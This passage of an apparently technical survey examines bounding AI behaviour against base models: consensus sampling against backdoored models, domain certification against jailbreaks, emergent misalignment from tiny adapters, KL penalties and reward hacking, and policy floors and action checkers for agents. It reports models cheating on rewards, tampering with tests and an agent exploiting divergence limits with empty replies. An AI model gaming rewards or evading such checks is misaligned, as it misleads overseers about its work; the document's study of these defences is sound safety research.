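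Cohen accepts that the method may still be useful in practice and proposes a stronger definition that covers everything a user does with the model. Differentially private training, which limits how much any single training item can affect the resulting model, meets this definition if no copyrighted expression appears in more than one item.

### Consensus sampling

The single-prompt failure happens because the combined model has to answer even when its parts hardly agree. Kalai and colleagues let it abstain. Their method also deals with a different problem, in which some of the models may be malicious and nobody knows which. The designer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe. Each round works as follows:

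1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it propose an output.
2. Ask all k models how likely they were to produce that output.
3. Accept it with probability equal to the average of the s smallest answers divided by the average of all k.
4. If R rounds pass without an acceptance, abstain.

Suppose there are three models, at least two of them safe. A malicious model gives some output a probability of 0.9, and the other two give it 0.001. The average of the two smallest probabilities is 0.001 and the overall average is about 0.3, so the method accepts the output only about once in 300 proposals. The method always accepts an output to which all three models give the same probability.

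In any one round, the chance of producing a given output is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. Over R rounds, the risk of harm is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. R corresponds to c. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which models are safe or which outputs are harmful. It also limits a malicious model to passing on at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information per answer, which is about 2.3 bits when R is 4.

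The drawback is that the method may abstain. If the two safe models overlap by 0.2, it abstains with a probability of at most 0.9^R after R rounds. Guaranteeing an answer 99% of the time then takes 44 rounds, which also multiplies the permitted risk by 44. Long texts can require far more rounds. Two models that overlap by 99% at every token are guaranteed an overlap of only about 0.7% over 500 tokens, which raises the number of rounds to about 1,400. Vyas and colleagues found low overlap even between language models trained in the same way, so Kalai and colleagues describe it as a crucial limitation. They expect better results for short, tightly specified answers, such as yes or no or a chemical formula. They also suggest having a small, trusted model write the answers with hints from larger ones.

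The main test of consensus sampling used an image generator and 30 prompts. One of three sources hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would have returned such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the malicious source gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made it simple to spot, and the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. The test confirms that the algorithm works as designed, but not that independently built models would agree often enough for it to be useful.

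The assumption that s models are safe has to hold for each prompt. Kalai and colleagues think this is more plausible for backdoors than for jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in several models, while a single jailbreak prompt often works on many. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task by tracking how often proposals fail.

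### Domain certification

One way to protect the bound against jailbreaks is to use a base model that never sees the prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this for chatbots with a single job, such as answering health questions. They train a small *guide* model only on text from that field. A large, capable model proposes an answer y of N tokens, and the system accepts it only if the large model finds it at most 2^(kN) times as likely as the guide does. After T rejected proposals, the system declines to answer. For every prompt x, including any jailbreak, this guarantees that

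$$P(y \mid x) \;\le\; 2^{kN}\,T\,G(y)$$

where G(y) is the probability that the guide writes y with no prompt at all.

This allowance grows with length, so the bound is useful only if the guide gives the answer's tokens low enough probabilities. Suppose k is 5 and T is 1. If the guide gives the tokens of a tax-fraud plan an average probability of 1%, each token multiplies the bound by 32 × 0.01 = 0.32, and a 20-token plan has a probability of at most about one in 8 billion. If the guide gives the tokens 5% each, the factor is 1.6, so the bound exceeds 1 and doesn't limit the plan's probability.

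Emde and colleagues tested a medical system with an 8-billion-parameter model and a guide about one-fortieth the size. They measured the loss in accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They counted an answer only if the large model got it right and the system would have let the correct answer through.

| Limit on the probability of each off-topic test answer | Score on PubMedQA |
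|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 47.7% |

Few other safety methods for language models have a guarantee that holds for every prompt, and at the looser setting the loss is moderate. But the limit applies to each answer separately. If there are 10,000 ways to phrase a forbidden answer, a limit of one in 100,000 on each allows up to a 10% chance of producing one of them. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about one in a billion for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one bad answer a year. That would be enough only if the limit covered all the bad answers together. They also calculate the limit from a sample of off-topic answers, because nobody can list them all.

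The guide also can't determine whether an answer is right. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot, where "once a year" is a good answer to a question about filing a tax report and a terrible one to a question about how often to shower. The guide isn't given the question, so it can't distinguish the two cases. It may also assign about the same probability to a dangerous piece of medical advice as to its opposite. The method keeps a medical chatbot on its subject but doesn't prevent it from recommending a wrong dose.

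### Why a small change to the weights is not a bound

All these methods compare output probabilities. Limiting how much training can change the model's weights would be simpler. Many developers already do something that looks like this when they freeze the original weights and train a *LoRA adapter*, a small addition to some of the weight matrices. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, which has 25 million numbers, the smallest adapter (rank 1) has 10,000.

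A rank-1 adapter has few parameters and can change the matrix in only one pattern, but its structure doesn't limit how large that change is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which examines how robust this kind of misbehaviour is, uses a rank-1 adapter with a scaling factor of 256. Even a small change in weights can change behaviour a lot, because its effects pass through many later layers and can make some outputs far more or less likely.

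*Emergent misalignment* is the best-known example. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write code with hidden security flaws also made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, such as by suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect consistently with rank-1 adapters in only a few layers, even in a model with half a billion parameters, according to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025). Such training takes little compute. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), one run with a larger adapter takes 20 to 75 minutes on a single processor.

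A likely explanation is that safety training suppresses bad behaviour without removing the ability to produce it. Several groups have found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil", and a slight push along one of them may bring the trait back. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change in weights than learning only the narrow bad habit. If so, a limit on the size of the weight change could block the narrow habit while still allowing broad misalignment.

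Kaczér and colleagues measured the effect in a model with 7 billion parameters and rank-32 adapters. They trained it on about 5,400 subtly harmful examples from one field at a time, then asked it general questions. Before training, 0.08% of its answers were misaligned. After training, the share was 4% for insecure code, 20% for bad medical advice, 25% for bad legal advice and 26% for bad security advice. A share of 26% is more than 300 times the original rate, so that model would have broken a ratio bound of 100, though the original rate is too low to measure precisely.

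### Defences that keep training near a safe model

The same researchers tested ways to prevent this during training. One penalises KL divergence from the original model, and another penalises changes in the network's internal activity. A third, persona vectors, adds the "evil" direction to that activity during training, so that training doesn't have to shift the weights towards it, and removes it afterwards. A fourth mixes in 5% harmless questions and answers, chosen because deliberately misaligned models assign the answers much lower probability than the original model does.

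They also tested whether the defences hinder harmless learning. One task was algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Another was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. In the third, a smaller model learned school mathematics by reinforcement learning.

| Training method | Misaligned answers, average of four fields | Swapped algebra, hardest level | Faroese questions | School mathematics |
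|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| No defence | 18.8% | 38% | 42% | 91% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0% | 45% | 88% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 39% | 49% | 38% |
| Selected harmless data | 1.0% | 38% | 40% | – |

The KL penalty cut misalignment by more than 90%, but the model couldn't learn the swapped algebra at all. It did learn Faroese, so the penalty doesn't block everything new. The algebra may have been harder because it contradicted what the model already knew, while the Faroese questions mostly added to it. Persona vectors reduced misalignment slightly more but ruined the reinforcement learning. On the school mathematics, the model reached 91% when the harmless data mixed into training was chosen at random instead of selected, the same as with no defence. The table omits the penalty on internal activity because it had almost no effect, leaving 18.8% of answers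 misaligned. Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences between the methods may be chance.

Like any penalty, the KL penalty isn't a bound. Kaczér and colleagues calculate the divergence only on the training examples, so there is no formal guarantee that a model that stays close to the original on questions about legal contracts will stay close on questions about dinner. In this experiment it mostly did, but Soligo and colleagues found that a little further training without the penalty brings the broad misbehaviour back. The most successful defence overall, the selected data, doesn't involve measuring distance from the original model.

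### Enforcing the ratio on the outputs

A designer who wants a guarantee for a fine-tuned model can ignore the weights and check each answer, as Vyas and colleagues do. The fine-tuned model proposes an answer y, and the software accepts it with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{c\,P_0(y)}{P(y)}\right\}$$

and otherwise abstains. The chance of giving any particular answer is then at most cP₀(y), whatever training did to the weights.

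With a ratio bound of 100, this would have limited misaligned answers in the security experiment to about 8%, compared with 26% for the unprotected model. Using the selected data kept them to 1.3% in the same experiment, though with no guarantee. A bound of 10 would lower the ceiling to 0.8%, but it would also reject more of what the model had learned. In the swapped algebra, for example, if the original model gives the right answer once in 10,000 attempts, a bound of 10 allows the trained model to give it at most once in 1,000, even if training has taught it to solve the problem every time.

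## Does staying close to a base model prevent exploitation of a flawed reward?

Developers usually keep a language model near its base model by penalising divergence during training, not by checking each answer afterwards. They do this because the reward they train on is flawed. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then trains to score well on those predictions. The reward model makes mistakes, and training can reinforce answers that it wrongly scores highly. *Reward exploitation*, or reward hacking, means scoring well in ways the designers didn't intend.

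### A price on divergence

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here r(y) is the reward for an answer y, π is the model in training, π₀ is the base model, and β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each nat of divergence. The software usually estimates this penalty token by token. If π gives a token a probability of 50% and π₀ gives it 5%, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 2.3, so at β = 0.1 the penalty for that token is 0.23.

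Because this is a penalty and not a hard limit, a large enough reward can pay for anything to which the base model gives some probability. The best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model in this formula as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

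Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The base model can't solve the task, but once in a million attempts it tampers with the tests. The ideal model tampers in 2.2% of attempts at β = 0.1 and in 99.8% at β = 0.05. A designer who doesn't know how often the base model tampers can't tell which of these rates a given β will produce.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula implies that no output can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely, or about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. But *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes the penalty as DeepSeek-R1's developers proposed, with a coefficient of 0.001. At that value the bound is e^1000, which is no limit in practice. The bound also applies only to the ideal model, which real training may not reach.

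### The overoptimisation curve

Human judgements are expensive, so to study how divergence affects quality, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then trained language models to score well on the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, a decline they call *overoptimisation*.

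With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to the starting model's score at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so quality peaked higher and at a greater distance from the starting model.

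Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the value of β. The penalty had the same effect as ending the training sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

If that holds generally, the penalty is a substitute for early stopping, and both require the designer to know roughly where the peak is. The gold model showed the peak in this experiment, but finding it in ordinary training would require people to keep judging samples as the model changes.

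The same number of nats can also reflect different amounts of optimisation, depending on the method. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest score is kept. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers moves the output distribution only about 10 nats from the base model. Both the improvement and the decline took far more divergence with reinforcement learning.

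*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for this curve also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges the quality of the outputs.

### Rewards with heavy tails

Gao's curve suggests that a small enough divergence is safe. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this isn't always true.

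Suppose the base model produces a certain nonsense answer once in a billion attempts, and the reward model wrongly scores it at 10,000. Ordinary answers score around zero. Raising the nonsense to 1% of answers costs

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99\ln 0.99 \approx 0.15 \text{ nats}$$

and adds 100 to the average score. To cancel that gain, β would have to be above about 660, which would also block almost all useful learning. The other 99% of answers are just as they were, so the training has bought a huge score and no real improvement.

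The new model can exploit a more extreme error while staying even closer to the base model. If the reward model scores another answer at 1,000,000, the new model needs to give it only once in 10,000 attempts to add the same 100 to its average reward. Even if the base model gives that answer once in 100 trillion attempts, the KL divergence from the base model is about 0.002 nats.

A model can exploit a flawed reward while staying close to the base model if the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such errors, some model can reach any given average score with a divergence from the base model as close to zero as you like. With *light-tailed* errors, this strategy requires too much divergence. For example, if the chance of an error above x were e^(−x), errors above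 10,000 would be so rare that raising their probability to 1% would require a divergence of about 100 nats.

They then checked two open reward models. The smaller one looked light-tailed on random strings of tokens. The larger one gave unclear results on random strings but looked light-tailed on text that a chatbot had written. A search for adversarial inputs to the larger model found one that scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3. Using it in 1% of answers would require 13 nats of divergence from the base model and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it can't rule out worse ones, but it is decent evidence that catastrophic exploitation of this kind wasn't a problem for that model.

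Light-tailed errors aren't enough for safety either. The proof that true quality then keeps rising as the penalty weakens also assumes that the errors are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails in practice, which would explain why Gao's models got worse.

A bounded reward removes the heavy tail but can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues describe a stock-trading agent whose designers clip its profits at some maximum, which leaves it no incentive to account for very large gains or losses. A bounded reward also doesn't stop the coding agent that tampers with its tests, because that agent's score never exceeds 1 anyway.

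### A base model that only imitates

The penalty measures distance from the base model, but people often trust the human behaviour that the model imitates rather than the model itself. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that the difference between the two matters more as agents become more capable.

Suppose a person would never press a certain button. The base model has too little data to rule this out, so it gives pressing the button a 1% chance. An agent that also presses it 1% of the time has zero divergence from the base model but infinite divergence from the person.

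Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that might have produced the human behaviour. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. The argument goes as follows:

1. For every program that fits the data, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then maximises the reward.
2. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so the longer program keeps its share of the weight.
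3. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, that share is about one in a million.
4. An agent can therefore wait for the event and switch to maximising reward at a one-off cost of about 14 nats, however long it then runs.

Real instructions would take more than 20 bits. But collecting more human data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. If maximising the reward is dangerous, the designer needs a budget for the agent's whole lifetime smaller than this one-off amount.

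Nobody can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, played a teacher that earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They had trouble finding a fixed penalty that worked, because either the reward outweighed the penalty or the teacher learned nothing. They therefore enforced a hard limit on the total KL divergence over each conversation of 256 tokens.

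With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty responses. The student then did the same, which the scoring model rated as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The first few empty responses used much of the teacher's limit, but later ones added little divergence because the base model assigned high probability to the pattern continuing. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty exchanges into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat version in 85% of comparisons and over the 20-nat version in 89%.

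This is good evidence that a KL limit can look tight per token and still allow a complete change of behaviour. In longer conversations with the same total KL divergence of 20 nats, the teacher was silent even more often, although its average divergence per token was lower.

The experiment is weaker evidence about imitation. Ten nats is enough to turn something the base model does once in 22,000 conversations into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often, and conclude that Mixtral overestimates the probability of silence because silence is simple. But a model trained on a broad mixture of text may have seen many broken transcripts with empty lines. Mixtral's prediction could then be accurate, and the mistake would be to treat Mixtral as an imitation of good teachers.

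One proposed remedy is a "pessimistic" base model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any reasonably plausible account of human behavior assigns to it. The remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. If the true account is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this base model must also stay close to how people actually behave. The idea resembles the copyright method that takes the smaller of two models' probabilities, and it has a similar drawback: the agent often can't act when the accounts differ. No one has yet found a practical way to build such a base model for a large model.

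### Charging more for rare outputs

KL charges for the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, which grows slowly. The *chi-squared divergence* charges for the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] - 1$$

For the nonsense answer that went from one in a billion to 1%, the KL divergence is 0.15 and the chi-squared divergence (χ²) is about 100,000. Limiting χ² also limits how much any average score can rise, to at most the score's standard deviation under the base model multiplied by the square root of χ². If χ² had to stay below 1, the nonsense answer could add only about 0.3 to the average score instead of 100. This bound gives no protection when the errors are so heavy-tailed that their standard deviation is infinite.

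Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overoptimisation when a model learns from a fixed set of preferences. They change one line of a standard training method to add a chi-squared term, and prove that the new version is robust to overoptimisation.

### Limiting where an agent ends up

An agent can stay close to the base model in every choice and still reach states the base model never reaches. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with a simulated insulin controller whose reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. The trained controller gives slightly less insulin than the baseline at each step, and over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A small correction in a poorly damped loop can cause the same problem.

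They therefore penalise differences in the *occupancy measure*, which is how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. If the flawed reward has a correlation r with the true reward under the baseline, they prove that

$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{measured gain}}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and measured rewards under the baseline. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the measured reward must rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before a real improvement is certain. They also prove that penalties on action probabilities alone generally can't give such a guarantee.

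The table gives the true reward in four of their tests, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin control (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
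| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions alone |

Without a penalty, exploitation was severe in every test. In the traffic test, the reward was average speed, and the automated cars learned to block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could move freely. Each of the penalties prevented the worst exploitation. Only the penalty on states and actions clearly improved insulin control, because the penalties on actions alone had to be so strong that they prevented almost all change.

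For a chatbot that gives a single answer, limiting states is equivalent to limiting actions, and the difference between KL and chi-squared is too small to be meaningful. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of limit to have different effects on language-model agents that use tools over many steps. Their results make every penalty look somewhat better than it would in practice, because they report each one at the strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who could measure true reward well enough to choose that strength wouldn't need the flawed reward.

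### Improving the reward instead

The other way to delay the peak is to correct the reward as training proceeds. Gao and colleagues calculate what would happen if developers collected fresh judgements and retrained the reward model in k rounds, each covering an equal share of the distance d. This adds a term, b·d·ln k, to their formula. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times as much improvement as one. The calculation assumes the constants stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

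For mathematics and programming, developers can check answers directly instead of using a reward model, which was the main reason many of them stopped worrying about the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. It drops the penalty on the grounds that a model must move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning.

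### Training practice in 2025 and 2026

Other open projects have also removed the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this as common practice and reports that it didn't cause overoptimisation or unstable training. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that the penalty made little difference to mathematical accuracy in tests on a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

Some developers keep a penalty but vary its strength. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different subjects benefit from different strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialist models by reinforcement learning, then combined them by distillation, in which one model learns to match the specialists' output. Distillation pulls the model towards the specialists, not back towards the base model. For tasks without a simple check, DeepSeek replaced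 conventional reward models with a language model that judges answers against written criteria. The judge is the same model that is being trained, so it could overlook the same flaws when judging answers as when writing them.

Even when training keeps a penalty for drifting from a reference model, that reference may change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, notes that the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning process, which lets the model drift further from the original.

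These are published recipes for open models, and companies with the strongest closed models may use different ones. The reports also mostly measure accuracy, which can stay high while a model learns to cheat on tasks with weaker checks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Lambert and colleagues that exploitation appeared under a weak KL penalty even when software could check the constraints that earned the reward.

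### How often current models exploit rewards

Reward exploitation is still measurable in released models. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives agents tools and opportunities to cheat, cheating rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, a related model that did not undergo the same reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, cheated in 0.6% of cases. This suggests that the training increased cheating, though the comparison covers only one model family.

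*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that violations across five sets of agent tasks generally increased from one release to the next, but fell with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The test conditions weren't identical, since some agents may have had easier access to the internet or to a project's past versions, where they could find solutions.

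A low cheating rate on one test offers limited reassurance. Across 21 games with planted loopholes, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's cheating rate in one setting didn't predict its rate in another. Starting from a better-behaved model may not prevent cheating either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model trained to have a good character still learned to cheat when it was later rewarded in coding environments that it could exploit.

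These comparisons between released models cannot isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because developers also changed the data, the rewards and much else. It is therefore unclear whether dropping the penalty has made exploitation more common.

### Keeping the base model's mix of honest work and cheating

When rewards are 0 or 1, the formula for the ideal model multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, whether the answer is honest or not. If the base model solves a task honestly in 20% of attempts and passes by cheating in 1%, about 5% of the ideal model's passes are cheats. Changing β changes how often the model passes but not the share of passes that are cheats.

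In small-scale tests with one training method, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that without a penalty for moving away from the base model, the share of cheating in the trained model ranged from 5% to 100%, depending on the conditions. Where training would have made cheating rarer than in the base model, raising the penalty's weight, β, to 0.3 brought the share of cheating back up to the base model's level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

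A KL penalty doesn't have to prevent the model from improving on the base model. Removing a bad output that the base model gives 2% of the time adds only about 0.02 nats of KL divergence, so if the reward scores that output as bad, the gain in reward can easily outweigh the penalty. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that any KL penalty creates some trade-off between reward and making bad outputs rarer, but found a noticeable effect only when the penalty was very strong. However, a flawed reward gives full marks to outputs that cheat, and the penalty contains no information about which outputs passed honestly.

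Staying close to a base model therefore helps slow overoptimisation and keep a model from adopting behaviour that its base almost never shows, provided the penalty is strong relative to the rewards. It can't make the model more honest than its base on tasks where cheating earns more reward. A designer who relies on it should measure how often the base model cheats on the tasks that training will reward, including long ones where an agent has many chances to cheat.

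## Can an AI agent be built as a checked procedure with limited learned choices?

A designer could start from a procedure that people have checked, instead of keeping an agent close to a base model. The procedure would be the baseline, and the correction would be the language model's choices, limited to those the procedure leaves open.

### Four possible baselines

The most familiar candidate is a fixed workflow, like the ones companies use to pay expenses or set up accounts. Software carries out the steps in a set order, and the model only picks between branches or fills in text. If every choice has a default, the workflow can run without the model.

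A designer could also use rules to set a minimum response. The rule "A manager must approve any payment above £10,000" sets a minimum level of caution, even though it doesn't describe how to do the job. The model can then be more cautious than the rule requires, but not less.

For tasks without a workflow, the baseline could be a plan that the model writes and a person reads and approves. Software then prevents the agent from departing from it. The baseline can be trusted only as far as the person understands the plan.

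The simplest baseline is to do nothing. This is often fine in office work, where an email can usually wait until tomorrow. It is much worse when ransomware is spreading through a network and the agent's job is to disconnect the infected machines.

### A minimum set by policy

*Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) combines a fixed workflow with a rule-derived minimum. Its system, Governed APA, sets up accounts and access rights for new employees of a contact-centre company. The model makes three choices for each employee. The most important is how much scrutiny the case needs, from "standard" through "enhanced" to "human approval required".

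Ordinary code works out the minimum from the employee's record:

- An employee with high data access who is also a manager, an executive or a contractor needs human approval.
- Any other employee with high data access, and any other contractor, needs enhanced scrutiny.
- Everyone else can have standard scrutiny.

The software then takes the stricter of the model's proposal and this minimum:

$$\text{level} = \max(\text{model's proposal},\ \text{policy minimum})$$

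If the model's answer is malformed, the software uses the level given by the rules. The final level therefore can't be more lenient than the policy allows, whatever the model outputs.

The team tested two small models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 166 synthetic records that the company considered realistic. The policy required human approval for 43 of them.

| System | Required approvals it requested (out of 43) | Unnecessary approvals it requested (out of 123) |
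|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 43 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 with the minimum | 43 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 43 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 with the minimum | 43 | 8 |

Qwen2.5 chose "enhanced" for all 43 sensitive cases. That level reflects some risk but is one level too low. The model was still right about human approval in 74% of all cases, because most employees didn't need approval. A company that looked only at overall accuracy could have missed the problem.

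The comparison is a bit unfair to the models, because the prompt didn't include the policy and they might have followed it if they had seen it. Pacella and colleagues also acknowledge that the perfect scores with the minimum in place result from the design, since the correct answers came from the same policy as the minimum.

The rules alone did as well as any version with a model. In one typical run, the software overrode Qwen2.5's choice for 143 of the 166 scrutiny levels. The model's useful contribution must therefore come from other tasks, such as drafting welcome emails and briefings for managers, which the minimum doesn't check.

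Of the agent designs in this section, this one comes closest to a bounded correction. The rules give a complete answer to one question, and the model can move that answer up by at most two levels. The guarantee covers only that question, not what other software does with the result, and it assumes that the employee's record and the policy are correct.

### Checking each action against written limits

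Other designs let the model propose any action but check each one before it takes effect. Nguyen's *VerAct* uses a symbolic check, which relies on explicit logic and arithmetic instead of a neural network. It enforces rules such as a maximum dose of medication, a financial threshold or a required order of steps.

Across 28,080 test episodes with four language models, VerAct completed the task 80.1% of the time and never violated a constraint. Guardrails that relied on generated code had a completion rate of 15.4%. Asking the models to verify their own actions made performance 41% worse, mostly because they made mistakes about the timing of events or in arithmetic.

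Checking a limit of 4 grams of a drug in any 24 hours, for example, is hard for a language model but easy for a program. The checker has to find every dose from the previous 24 hours and add them to the new one. A program with an accurate record does this the same way every time, while a model may count a dose from 25 hours ago or miss one from last night.

A correct checker should allow no violations of the limits it contains, so finding none mainly confirms that the software works. The 80.1% is more informative because it shows that the checks left the agents enough freedom to do most of the tasks. Neither number shows whether the checker is missing an important limit.

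### Permissions and autonomy budgets

Some actions are acceptable once but harmful if an agent repeats them. In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington designed Agent-Lock for agents that can disconnect computers, block network addresses and revoke accounts in response to cyberattacks. Agent-Lock gives these agents *autonomy budgets*, which are quotas on disruptive actions for each machine or account over a period of time. It also calls in a person if an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within a minute.

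Agent-Lock also blocks every disruptive action against the most critical machines, such as those that handle logins for the whole organisation, and treats unknown machines as critical. The proof that the agent can't disrupt these machines is short because the rule doesn't depend on the model's output. But the proof assumes the machines are labelled correctly and each tool does only what its designers modelled. The rule could block a necessary action if a critical machine is infected.

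Addington tested the system on 50 synthetic incidents, running each five times. On genuine threats, the share of correct and completed responses fell from 98% to 94%. Harmful or incorrect actions fell from 14% to zero on harmless anomalies, and from 22% to zero on incidents designed to trick the agent. The reduction in harmful or incorrect actions outweighs the lost responses, but the experiment tested only the checks on individual plans, not the limits on sequences of actions, which include the budgets.

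The checks take little time. Agent-Lock's took 54 milliseconds on average, and a similar system for cloud computing, described in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026), added a median of 12.4 milliseconds. A language model often takes several seconds to choose an action, so speed is not a serious objection to these designs.

Permissions can also depend on the agent's surroundings. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes an "autonomy envelope", which sets the agent's level of autonomy, the tools it may use and how long it may act before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a care robot is told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. If staff are performing a clinical procedure in Room 15, the system blocks that visit but allows the others.

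This is the agent's version of an operating region, but it has to cover permissions and social rules as well as physical conditions. The paper argues that one check can't cover everything, because some facts become available only while the agent is working, so it uses three layers of checks. If each layer fails at most 1% of the time, all three hold at least 97% of the time. Nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate those failure rates for agents whose conditions keep changing.

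### When refusing to act is unsafe

A blocked agent usually does nothing, which can be the wrong response. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle 10 metres ahead, an agent that refuses to steer will crash it in one second. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues therefore train a guardrail that can replace a dangerous action with a better one.

They start with a margin ℓ, which measures how far the current state s is from failure. For a car, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or the edge of the road. For a shopping agent, it could be the amount of money in the account beyond what the user needs to live on. The guardrail learns to estimate

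$$V(s) = \max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{t}\ \ell(s_t)$$

which is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does its best to avoid failure from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable.

Suppose the user has £200 to spare and expects no income, and the agent is about to sign a three-month contract at £80 a month with no right to cancel. The three payments would reduce the margin to £120, £40 and then −£40. A check on today's balance would allow the contract, but V after signing is −40, so the monitor should reject it. The fallback policy then supplies another action, such as removing the contract from the basket.

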